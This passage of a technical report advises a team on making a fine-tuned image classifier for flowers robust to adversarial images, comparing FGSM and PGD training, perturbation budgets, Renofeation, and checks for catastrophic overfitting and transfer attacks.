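Training the biases is a sensible choice because it gives the best clean accuracy and close to the highest robust accuracy. AutoAttack ran on only 1,000 images, so small differences in the AutoAttack columns mean little. The team could use FGSM to try 20 combinations of settings in under three hours, compared with nearly eleven for PGD, and then train the final model once with PGD.

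This training lowers clean accuracy. Chin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.71% with the same number of flower images, about 11 points more than the robust Swin. If that loss is too large, the team could train for a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. Biases trained with PGD at that budget gave 86.65% clean accuracy and 63.4% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

If no robust version of the required network exists, the team should train with PGD, starting from ordinary weights and gradually raising the perturbation budget. There is no comparable evidence for single-step training in that case.

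If the team moved the classifier to a server and kept its weights private, it could use Renofeation. On the flowers dataset, Renofeation kept clean accuracy at 95.59% and cut the success rate of attacks built on the public model to 2.86%, from 14.07% under ordinary fine-tuning. Renofeation would not protect against an attacker who searches for adversarial images by querying the classifier.

Whichever method the team uses, it should set aside some training images and measure accuracy on them under PGD after every epoch. If that accuracy collapses while accuracy under FGSM stays high, catastrophic overfitting has begun and the team should switch to PGD training. The team can leave AutoAttack until the model is finished, because it is slow. Testing a range of budgets with it took Ngnawé and colleagues at least four hours per model, compared with five minutes or less for the simpler attack.

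The team should also attack the finished model with perturbations computed on the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from. If these cause more errors than the white-box attack, the white-box test has failed to measure the finished model's robustness.
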